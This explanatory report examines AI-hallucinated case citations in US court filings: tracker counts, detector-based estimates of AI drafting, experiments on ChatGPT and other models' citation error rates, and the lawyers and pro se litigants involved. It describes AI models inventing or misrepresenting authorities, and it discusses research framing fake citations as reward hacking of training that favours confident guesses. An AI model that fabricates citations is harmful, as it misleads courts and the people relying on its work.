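|---|---|---|---|
| Filings (F) | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | × 1.05 |
| Share drafted with AI (a) | 2% | 6% | × 3 |
| Share of those with a false citation (e) | 2.5% | 2% | × 0.8 |
| Chance that a court notices and writes about it (n) | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |
| Chance that a tracker records it (r) | 50% | 80% | × 1.6 |
| Documented cases | 25 | 252 | × 10.1 |

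In this example, the count rises tenfold, about as much as Laine AI's did during 2025, although an AI-drafted filing has become a fifth less likely to contain a false citation. The number of filings with false citations grows only 2.5-fold, from 500 to 1,260. The rest of the rise comes from courts and trackers finding a larger share of them.

The count can also fall when the filings are as bad as before. If judges get used to false citations and stop mentioning them, n falls, and so does the number of documented cases. That is another possible reason for the slowdown in the autumn of 2026.

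### How many filings there are

The most quoted estimate of how common the problem is comes from Clio, a company that sells legal AI. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million US cases in the Docket Alarm database that were filed since January 2023. That is about one in 41,000, or 0.002%. Those 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings, so the rate per filing is about one in 210,000. Clio concludes that hallucinations are "extraordinarily rare".

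The figure of 955 US cases was already old when Clio used it. An earlier version of the same text on LexBlog gives the same US figure and about 1,400 cases worldwide. Clio later raised the worldwide number to 1,600 without changing the US one. With the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill found in October 2026, the rate would be about one in 27,000.

Both figures are minimums because they include only the false citations that someone caught. Clio says this too, and adds that the denominator covers all filings, including those written without AI.

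The denominator also includes many cases where a false citation was never likely. American state courts receive about 15 million civil cases a year, according to *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), and in California defendants respond to fewer than 9% of debt collection cases. A routine debt complaint alleges that someone owes money, which seldom requires citing precedent. If the defendant never answers, the case may contain no legal argument.

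Federal courts allow a fairer comparison. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They counted 41,490 pro se cases in fiscal year 2025, 16.8% of the total, which implies about 247,000 cases. The University of Illinois Chicago's law library found 367 documented federal cases involving AI-hallucinated citations in 2025. That is one for about every 670 cases filed, roughly sixty times Clio's rate. The two sources don't cover exactly the same months, and the library may include prisoner and criminal cases, but neither difference is likely to account for a factor of sixty.

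The number of court filings has been growing, especially among people without lawyers, who account for most documented cases of hallucinated citations. The pro se share of federal civil cases stayed around 11% for almost two decades, through fiscal 2023 (11.4%), then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of cases brought by lawyers barely changed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 2.8 million federal filings, where the share of cases with a pro se plaintiff rose from 11.3% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.9% after it.

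The average case also has more docket entries, which include court orders as well as the parties' filings. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average pro se case had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9 before AI. For cases with lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5.

Whether AI caused the rise in pro se cases is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings started to increase in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was also growing. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

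Shah and Levy say they cannot identify a causal effect, but they think the pattern is hard to explain without AI because the increase is concentrated in simpler kinds of lawsuit, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases, and appears in nearly every state. They also say the pro se share was stable through the Great Recession, whereas Georgetown Law reads their data as showing a rise from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. If Georgetown Law is right, a recession alone can produce an increase more than half as large as the recent one. Whatever caused the recent increase, more pro se filings mean more chances for a false citation.

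Civil cases in state courts increased from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators don't know whether AI is responsible for the increase.

### How many filings AI helped to write

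Shah and Levy also tried to measure AI drafting directly. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they sampled 200 federal civil complaints from a public archive on CourtListener by picking a random day and then a random case from that day. They removed the header that the court's system adds and ran the text through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that it contained AI-generated text.

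| Year of complaint | Complaints tested | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 800 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 200 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 200 | 36 | 18.0% |

With only 200 complaints a year, the shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 7% for 2024 and 13% to 24% for early 2026. These ranges don't overlap, so sampling error alone doesn't explain the increase, but it could be much larger or smaller than fivefold.

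The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and pro se litigants, but pro se complaints are underrepresented. Documents reach the archive when users of a browser extension open them, and those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers. Shah and Levy call their result a lower bound because the true share is higher if pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do.

If AI helped to write 10.5% of the 247,000 complaints in 2025, that is about 26,000 complaints, and the 367 documented cases would equal about 1.4% of them. That is hundreds of times higher than 0.002%, but it is not an error rate, because it leaves out false citations that nobody caught and many of the documented errors were in later motions and briefs.

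Cohen-Sasson measured AI drafting without a commercial detector, by scoring pro se complaints on three features of style and setting a threshold based on complaints written before ChatGPT. Some older complaints also exceed the threshold, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share. After this subtraction, 13.9% of complaints from after November 2022 show signs of AI drafting. The figure covers only complaints written freely rather than on a court form, in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes. It is an average over almost three years, so if AI drafting grew throughout, the latest share would be higher.

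Surveys produce much larger numbers because they measure AI use more broadly. Hicks cites one from the summer of 2026 in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarize an email would count as a user, even if they had never filed any AI-generated text.

### The Stanford study of state courts

In November 2026, Stanford researchers published *Detection Objection*, a study of complaints in four state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the study was the first attempt to measure AI drafting in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases.

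To test a detector, you need documents whose origin you know. Filings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can serve as the human examples. Reliable examples of AI text are harder to find, since people rarely say that a chatbot wrote their complaint. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how researchers used filings from the Charlotin database, because AI almost certainly helped to write a document in which a court has found invented cases. They combined these filings with a set of controls into a benchmark called PhantomDocket.

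They then developed a method called ScoreMix to calibrate the detectors' scores. It estimates the share of filings in a group that resemble the ones containing hallucinations more than those from before ChatGPT, but it doesn't classify individual complaints as AI-written.

In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints that showed signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. San Francisco's share was also above a third. These figures exclude debt collection cases, so they don't represent all civil lawsuits in the two counties. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that the share among pro se complaints in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, and that about a third of lawyers' complaints there also showed signs of AI.

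Santa Clara County is in Silicon Valley, where people may well have taken up AI earlier than elsewhere, so its numbers shouldn't be applied to the whole country. But its 72% figure for pro se litigants supports Shah and Levy's view that a sample with too few of them gives too low a result.

### How far to trust AI detectors

In the same study, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of a single set of Santa Clara complaints from 2026, depending on its settings, which is a strong reason for caution about this kind of research. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, so it gives detectors less information, and detector companies may not have trained their products on legal documents. Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used, was one of two that either failed to detect AI automatically or needed extensive tuning.

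Georgetown Law had already criticized Shah and Levy on this point. The benchmark they cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text. Other studies have found that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text. In one study, paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Georgetown Law wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as filed by self-represented litigants, but that error does not affect its criticism of the detector.

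False alarms and misses distort the result in opposite directions. If a detector catches a share s of AI-written documents and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and it flags a share q of all documents, then the true share p is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Shah and Levy have good evidence about f, the rate at which Pangram wrongly flags human-written text as AI-generated, because it comes from legal text. Pangram flagged one of 800 complaints from before 2023, which makes f about 0.1%. Allowing for chance, f is unlikely to be above 0.7%.

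A gap remains because most of those 800 complaints probably came from lawyers. Pangram might wrongly flag pro se writing more often, particularly when the writer's first language is not English. But even if it wrongly flagged one in ten pro se complaints, and these made up 16.8% of the sample, that would add less than two percentage points, which is too little to explain a figure of 18%.

They have no comparable test of how many AI-written complaints Pangram misses. Judging by the general benchmark, it misses at most about 4%, which would put the true share for early 2026 at just under 19%. If it misses half, the true share would be about 36%. So the 18% estimate is much more likely to be too low than too high.

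The Stanford researchers don't rely on a detector's default settings, and they describe their estimates as conservative. The weak point in their method is the choice of known AI documents, which are filings that cite invented cases. People who file invented cases are careless by definition, and they may leave in more of a chatbot's style than people who edit the text. Careful users would then be harder to detect, and their number may be growing. The researchers expect detection to get harder as developers train models to imitate human writing.

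These studies leave little doubt that AI drafting has grown quickly, but they provide much weaker evidence of how many filings it now affects. All three examined complaints, which mainly set out facts, while false citations are more likely in motions and briefs, where parties argue about the law.

### How many AI-drafted filings have a false citation

A filing written with the help of AI may have good citations or none. Riana Pfefferkorn told Focal News that "the mere use of AI in drafting a document doesn't imply anything about ..."

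The chance that a filing contains a false citation depends on the number of citations as well as on the model. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI contain markedly more citations than other complaints. Suppose each citation has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that a filing with k citations contains at least one false citation is then 1 − 0.99^k, which is 4.9% for five citations and 18.2% for twenty. If a better model halves the risk per citation, a filing with twenty citations still has a 9.5% chance, nearly twice that of a filing with five citations from the worse model.

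So e can rise while models improve, and the number of bad filings can rise even if e falls. Liu and colleagues expect something like this for the work of checking citations, because cheaper drafting leads to more filings and so to more citations to check. They cite the idea of a Jevons paradox in legal practice, after Jevons's observation that more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal.

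The growth in AI drafting accounts for only part of Laine's tenfold rise. Interpolating between Shah and Levy's yearly figures suggests that the AI share of federal complaints roughly doubled from early 2025 to the end of that year. Their case numbers also imply about 14% more federal civil cases in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024. Together, these increases explain a factor of 2.3, so the other three links must account for a factor of more than four. Either AI-drafted filings became four times as likely to contain a false citation within nine months, or courts and trackers got much better at finding false citations, or some of each. People may have started to trust AI with legal arguments as well as with telling their story, which would raise e, but that alone probably wouldn't raise it fourfold.

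The most direct way to measure how common these filings are is to take a random sample of briefs and check every citation, whether or not a court complained about it. If 1% of briefs had a false citation, a sample of 1,000 would turn up about ten, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.5% and 2%. Shah and Levy plan to study the extent of hallucinated citations in their documents. Repeating such sampling over several years would show whether the rate is rising, which a count of decisions cannot show.

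### Who notices, and when

Bloomberg Government reports that opponents are often the first to spot false citations. But when the defendant in a debt case never answers, no opponent checks the citations.

Even an opponent with a lawyer can miss hallucinated citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court imposed a sanction of about $10,000 in 2025 for a brief that contained them. According to Clio, the court denied the other side's request for legal fees because that side should have caught the errors.

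The difference between state and federal entry counts suggests that most false citations in state courts go unrecorded. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation, but they accounted for only about 340 of Charlotin's 1,058 US entries in June 2026. A federal case is therefore at least 19 times as likely as a state case to end up in the database. Some of that gap must be due to the many state cases that involve little or no legal argument. A lack of AI use does not convincingly explain it, at least in Santa Clara or San Francisco. State trial judges also rule on many matters orally or in short orders that no research service publishes, so a judge can notice a false citation without creating a record that a tracker could find.

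An invented case is also much easier to notice than a misrepresented one. Fabrications made up 54% of the errors in Charlotin's US entries from late May 2026, but their share of all filed errors could be considerably lower.

Judges and opposing lawyers have almost certainly become more alert since 2023, when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could say they had no idea ChatGPT might invent cases. Publicity about each sanction gives opposing lawyers in later cases a reason to check citations. The alertness now extends well beyond a few judges. In April 2026, Charlotin told Michigan Public of a single day with ten cases from ten different courts. Nobody has measured how much the share of bad filings that get noticed has risen, but an increase would make the count of decisions grow faster than the number of bad filings.

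Decisions also lag behind filings, by almost four months in *Mata*. If bad filings double every quarter and decisions come one quarter later, there are always half as many decisions as new bad filings. When filings start to fall, decisions keep rising for another quarter. The flat number of decisions in the spring of 2026 therefore reflects what people filed in the winter more than what they filed that spring.

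### What trackers record

According to its description, reproduced by Princeton University, Charlotin's database does not track the "(necessarily wider) universe of all fake citations".

When Charlotin started his database in April 2025, he found three or four examples a month, Slashdot reports. By that November, he often received that many in a day. Part of this increase came from more people looking. Freund, one of the lawyers who search for such decisions, had publicly flagged more than four dozen that year.

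If Laine's 25 cases in early 2025 cover one quarter, they average about eight a month, twice as many as Charlotin was finding at first. So if Laine used the database, contributors had probably added some of the earlier decisions by the time of Laine's count. If the 25 were only half of the cases from that period, the true number would be 50, and the rise to 249 would be fivefold instead of tenfold.

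A count by date of the decisions that carry a Westlaw or Lexis notice would show how steep the rise was in a source that did not start in April 2025.

### *State v. Smith* and citations of unknown origin

Trackers can also overcount. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, a criminal appeal in which the defendant's brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and conceded that she had not checked enough. She could not explain how the citations got there, but she said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief.

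According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them without deciding where the citations came from. It also referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel and repeated that lawyers have to verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

Axis Intelligence included *Smith* in its LLM Production Incident Tracker, a list of 48 supposedly documented AI failures. The entry correctly reports the lawyer's denial but names generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that find false citations without establishing their origin. Whether *Smith* meets Charlotin's looser rule depends on how one reads the opinion.

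The denial doesn't prove much either. Earlier in 2026, the same court called Omaha lawyer Greg Lake's brief in a divorce case "potentially AI-generated", according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). Lake denied using AI, although 57 of the brief's 63 citations had errors, News Channel Nebraska reported in *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Lawyer Over AI Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026), citing a local television station, reports that he later admitted using it.

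Two false citations are weaker evidence of AI use than 57 errors, because a person can misremember a case or copy a bad reference from someone else's brief. The lawyer in *Smith* may also have told the truth about her own writing but relied on research or notes from a chatbot.

Some entries, like this one, may be human mistakes, so the count is not strictly a minimum for AI errors. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the rise, though. Courts discussed invented authorities only occasionally before 2023, and there is no obvious reason why people would have begun inventing hundreds of cases a year without AI.

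## Do newer AI models still invent cases?

Newer AI models still invent cases, though far less often than ChatGPT did in 2023. How often they do so depends a lot on whether they look up cases before citing them. Nobody has measured the error rate of real AI-drafted filings, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers had models write legal documents and then checked the citations.

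### Why a language model produces a false citation

A language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every word or fragment that could come next and adds one of the likely ones to the text. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer adjusts the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of existing text.

Suppose the model is drafting a motion and has just stated a rule of law. In legal writing a citation usually comes next, so the model is likely to produce a party's name, then "v.", another name, a volume number, "F.3d", a page number, and a court and year in parentheses. It produces each part based on what is probable, without comparing the result with a list of real cases. If the case is famous, thousands of documents in the training text contain the same sequence, and the correct volume number is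 far more probable than any other. If only a few documents have ever cited the case, many numbers are about equally probable, and the model still produces one of them.

Models also fabricate a larger share of academic references when their training text covers a subject less. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for references in four scientific fields. All ten fabricated a larger share when asked for recent work than when asked for classic work, which more documents mention. The overall difference was 19 percentage points. Naser also cites a study of mental health topics in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

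A model could instead write that it has no case to cite. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard training and testing discourage this because they reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) summarizes their argument. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then scores higher on average than "I don't know" even if it has only a 1% chance of being right, because it earns an average of 0.01 points instead of zero.

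If a test gives one point for a right answer and deducts c points for a wrong one, a guess with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average. That is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), so with a three-point penalty, the model should guess only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Legal work resembles a test with a penalty, since a fabricated citation usually does a lawyer more harm than a missing one.

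Naboulsi tested part of this explanation on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, medicine and scientific literature. Some asked for well-known works, some for obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% before post-training (the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a chatbot) to 56.7% after it. Any citation a model gave for a question without a correct one was bound to be false, so the 56.7% rate doesn't describe ordinary use.

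Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a smaller effect, 28.4 points smaller in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points smaller in the one Naboulsi registered in advance. Naboulsi thinks post-training may teach models to fabricate by rewarding answers that look well sourced, but calls this "possibly, but not proven". But a chatbot that simply does what the user asks would also behave this way.

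Naser's results also suggest that models invent references partly because users ask for them. The ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT likewise invented cases only after Schwartz asked for some. But lawyers can't avoid the problem by not asking, because a brief has to cite authorities.

### What changes when the model can search

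The usual way to connect a model to a case database is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the database for the opinions that best match the user's question and adds their text to the prompt. The model can then copy a case's name and numbers from a real document instead of reconstructing them from training.

Several things can still go wrong. The model may not run a search, or the database may lack the right case. The search may return an opinion that uses the right words but decides a different question, or one that a later court overturned. The model may also summarize the right opinion wrongly, or add citations from its training to the ones it found. Invented cases come mainly from writing without searching, while a bad search or summary usually leads the model to cite a real case that does not support the argument.

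*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, illustrates how much the rate of invented citations depends on whether the model searches. With a search tool available, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no citations. Some small open models rarely or never used the tool and invented far more. One of them, Qwen3-8B, invented 19.2% of the sections it cited.

Even without the tool, the best models in *NitiBench+* almost never cited a law or section that does not exist. Extra legal training reduced one weaker model's rate of these errors only modestly, from 14.9% to 11.1%. The good results may not carry over to American cases, because statutes are a fairly short list that legal texts repeat constantly. CourtListener alone has more than 18 million case citations, according to Hicks, and many of those cases have had few readers.

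### The Princeton experiment

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published the most direct test on American case law. They tested eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default for free users in the browser, so these are the models a pro se litigant would most likely have used.

The researchers collected real filings with hallucinated content and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. One of the 92 prompts asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay court fees. The prompt describes her finances and includes the instruction "Cite relevant cases to support the objection."

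The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its reporter citation belonged to a case with another name. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" is false because that volume and page lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

The table gives the results for three of the models and applies them to a brief with 20 citations.

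| Model | Share of citations that were false | Expected false citations in 20 | Chance of at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 5 | 99.7% |
| Best version of GPT-4o (mid-2024) | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − h)^20, where h is the share of false citations, and again assumes that errors are independent. They probably cluster, since an obscure subject makes several citations in the same brief harder to get right. Clustering lowers the chance that a given brief has any false citations, so 74% is probably somewhat too high, but it does not change the expected number of false citations.

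Liu and colleagues conclude that hallucination rates are no longer consistently falling. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But almost any later model will look worse next to the best of several earlier ones, and GPT-5.1's rate was only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on missing legal authority, also states that the problem has not faded with newer models, but it relies on the same experiment.

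Naser independently tested two generations of small models from two companies and also found that the newer ones still fabricated academic references. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fabricated 11.4% of its references, down from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Haiku rose from 48.8% in version 3.5 to 56.8% in version 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as its predecessor, so part of its improvement may come from leaving out doubtful ones.

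The biggest uncertainty in the Princeton experiment is whether the models could search the web, which the researchers' description doesn't mention. If the models could not, the 6.57% figure may be too high for someone who used the ChatGPT website in late 2025 with search switched on.

The prompts may also have inflated the rates, because they came from filings in which AI had already made errors. The two examples in the paper's appendix both concern the same plaintiff's request for a fee waiver, so the 92 prompts may cover fewer kinds of dispute than their number suggests.

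In another respect the rates are too low, because the experiment did not count false quotations, wrong pincites or real cases that do not support the argument. It also tested only free OpenAI models.

### More citations, to less familiar cases

Newer models in the Princeton experiment put more citations into each document and drew on a wider range of cases. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions. Half of the cases it cited had more than 500 citations elsewhere, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. A less famous case may fit the client's facts better, but a judge or opposing lawyer is less likely to recognize it and may have to look it up.

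A lower error rate also makes each error harder to find. On average, a checker would have to look up 4 citations from GPT-3.5 to find a false one, 15 from GPT-5.1 and 81 from the best GPT-4o. Finding no errors in ten citations from the best GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that the next ten are correct.

When a search of a free database finds nothing, the case may be invented, but the database may also be unable to identify a real case. For another part of their paper, Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener, a free database, could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

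Suppose CourtListener also fails to find 10% of the real citations in an AI-written brief. If GPT-5.1 wrote a brief with 20 citations, about 1.3 would be false and another 1.9 would be real but missing from the database. With the best GPT-4o, about 0.25 would be false and 2 would be real but missing. So the better the model, the more likely it is that a missing citation is real, and the more often the checker needs a paid database to confirm it.

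The same problem affects research on hallucination rates. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) concludes that the share of citations missing from a database cannot be used as a hallucination rate, because that share depends on how complete the database is. The Princeton experiment is less prone to this error because the researchers also used Westlaw.

### Legal research products

Companies that sell legal research tools have long presented database search as the solution to hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations in 2023, and Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. In the version published in 2025, they found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These figures describe products from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest.

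Those rates were still much better than those of chatbots of the time. An earlier Stanford study found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries, according to Stanford HAI. The study tested three models, including GPT-3.5, on more than 200,000 queries each. The queries ranged from who wrote an opinion to whether two decisions conflict, and Stanford HAI notes that the models did worse on the more complex ones.

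Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so their 17% to 33% includes many answers that cited only real cases. Other authors often misreport this figure. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, for instance, describes it as the share of responses with false citations. The figure also measures errors per answer, whereas the Princeton rates are per citation, so a tool with a 17% rate is not necessarily worse than GPT-5.1 at 6.57%.

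Tests of later tools suggest that search matters more to accuracy than whether the product is made for lawyers. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes how the testing company Vals AI compared products available in July 2025. The legal tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, and ChatGPT, which searched the web by default, scored 80%.

LLRX also describes an experiment with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, had about the same hallucination rate in their work as students without AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive.

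Some court cases about false citations have also involved legal research products. In *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920, a Sixth Circuit decision from April 2026, counsel had used CoCounsel, an AI legal assistant from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. UNC Law Library cites *Farris* as an example of hallucination in systems with retrieval. One decision can't show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, but subscribing to a specialist tool clearly doesn't replace reading the cases.

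### From invented cases to misused ones

As more models search before they write, invented cases should become less common, and errors about real cases should make up a larger share of the mistakes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 950 conversations about law, medicine, academic research and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an AI judge opened the sources. A claim failed if its source was wrong or did not exist, or if the source was real but did not support the claim.

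Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, had a failure rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it, averaged over the four subjects. Claims that went beyond what the cited source supported remained common even with search. These rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human reviewers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Fan and colleagues chose questions about specialized subjects to make the test difficult, so its rates do not represent everyday legal research.

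There is less evidence about models from the second half of 2026. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested AI-written briefs using case law from CourtListener and records from federal lawsuits. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside. They also conceded points unnecessarily and dropped strong arguments from the client's earlier filings.

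A brief that cites only real cases can still contain any of these errors. Hicks gives no error rates and does not claim that the models never invented a case. Harvey benefits from a test that makes legal AI look powerful but in need of specialists. Hicks writes for the Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener and supplied the data.

Harvey also has a benchmark for general legal work, in which models use software tools to complete whole tasks. Vals AI (2026) runs it on tasks that Harvey has not made public. In the ranking of 19 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 came 40th with a score of 4.17%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra came 44th with 1.67%. A model has to meet a list of criteria for each task and can fail by leaving out an argument even if all its citations are correct, so these scores don't measure hallucination.

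The shift towards misused cases therefore seems real for strong models that search, but nobody knows how large it is. For free models, the Princeton results end with GPT-5.1, now about a year old. Running the same 92 prompts on the free models of late 2026, with and without search, would show whether the rise after GPT-4o was temporary. Liu and colleagues want AI companies to build citation checks into their free models, have those models decline legal work they can't do well, or have them pass it to a stronger model.

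Invented cases were still common in court filings in late May 2026, when most of the US decisions in the Charlotin database involved at least one fabrication. Many of the filers may have used free or outdated models. If AI errors continue to shift from inventing cases to misrepresenting real ones, which is harder to notice, the number of documented incidents could fall faster than the number of misleading filings.

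## Who submits these filings, and why were the citations not checked?

Most people whom US courts catch relying on hallucinated content represent themselves. In October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 pro se litigants and 587 lawyers among the 1,492 US entries in the Charlotin database. The other 20 or so entries mostly involve experts, judges and prosecutors.

Lawyers' share of cases has barely changed while the number of cases has risen sharply. Based on Vaquill's yearly figures and Langham's totals, lawyers account for 4 of 11 cases in 2023, 14 of 37 in 2024, 207 of 524 in 2025 and 361 of roughly 920 in 2026, or between 36% and 40% every year. Cases rose at about the same rate among lawyers and pro se litigants, so the growth in pro se litigation can't be the main explanation.

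Pro se litigants are still over-represented. They brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025 but account for 59% of the database's US entries. If federal courts had the same split as the whole database, a pro se case would be about seven times as likely to produce an entry as a case brought by a lawyer. The real ratio is probably lower, because the database also covers state courts, where more people represent themselves. Pro se litigants also often face a lawyer who has a Westlaw subscription and a strong reason to look up their citations.

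### Why pro se litigants check less

The two main obstacles to checking citations are not having a paid legal database and not knowing that AI can invent cases. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to check. Liu and colleagues cite court decisions from Colorado and Washington state on these obstacles.

Filers who do check may not know what the result means, because CourtListener can't identify every real citation. A lawyer who finds nothing there can try Westlaw, but a pro se litigant has to guess whether the case is fake, and may ask the chatbot whether it is real, as the lawyer Steven Schwartz did in *Mata v. Avianca*.

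Warnings are also less likely to reach people who aren't lawyers. Bar associations publish ethics opinions on AI and offer courses to their members, but Pfefferkorn (2025) points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that no number of these will help non-lawyers.

### Which lawyers

Pfefferkorn's study is the most careful look at the lawyers in the database. She downloaded the US entries on 9 October 2025 and kept the 114 cases that involved lawyers or paralegals, whose court orders date from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the orders to identify the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms, sometimes guessing whether someone practised alone. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the firm total is 129.

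| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Solo and small practices therefore make up 90% of the total. Whether they are over-represented depends on their share of American litigators. Pfefferkorn doesn't give that share, though she describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. If 90% of litigators worked in such practices, their risk per lawyer would be the same as that of other litigators. If the share were 75%, their risk would be three times as high, and at 60% it would be six times as high. The comparison should be with litigators rather than all lawyers, because many lawyers at large firms draft contracts and never file anything in court.

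There are good reasons to expect some real difference between small and large firms. Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and a lack of support, and a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to read the brief before filing. But the 90% figure doesn't establish that small firms are more careless.

The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases (56%) and the defendant's in 35 (31%). The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and probate that don't fit this division. If both sides were equally likely to be at fault, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap may largely reflect firm size, since individuals who sue a company tend to hire a small practice, while the company can afford a large one.

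The cases come from ordinary legal work. Among the 587 entries that involved lawyers in October 2026, Vaquill found 135 contract disputes, 76 tort cases, 68 civil rights cases and 61 employment cases.

### Large firms and government lawyers

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated and misquoted authorities, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026). Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors, and a Sullivan & Cromwell partner apologized to the judge nine days after the filing.

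Sullivan & Cromwell had safeguards that a solo lawyer lacks. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the partner wrote that the firm had comprehensive policies and training requirements. Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors* reports that the firm also admitted its standard review had missed the errors. So both the lawyers who prepared the motion and the reviewers failed to catch them.

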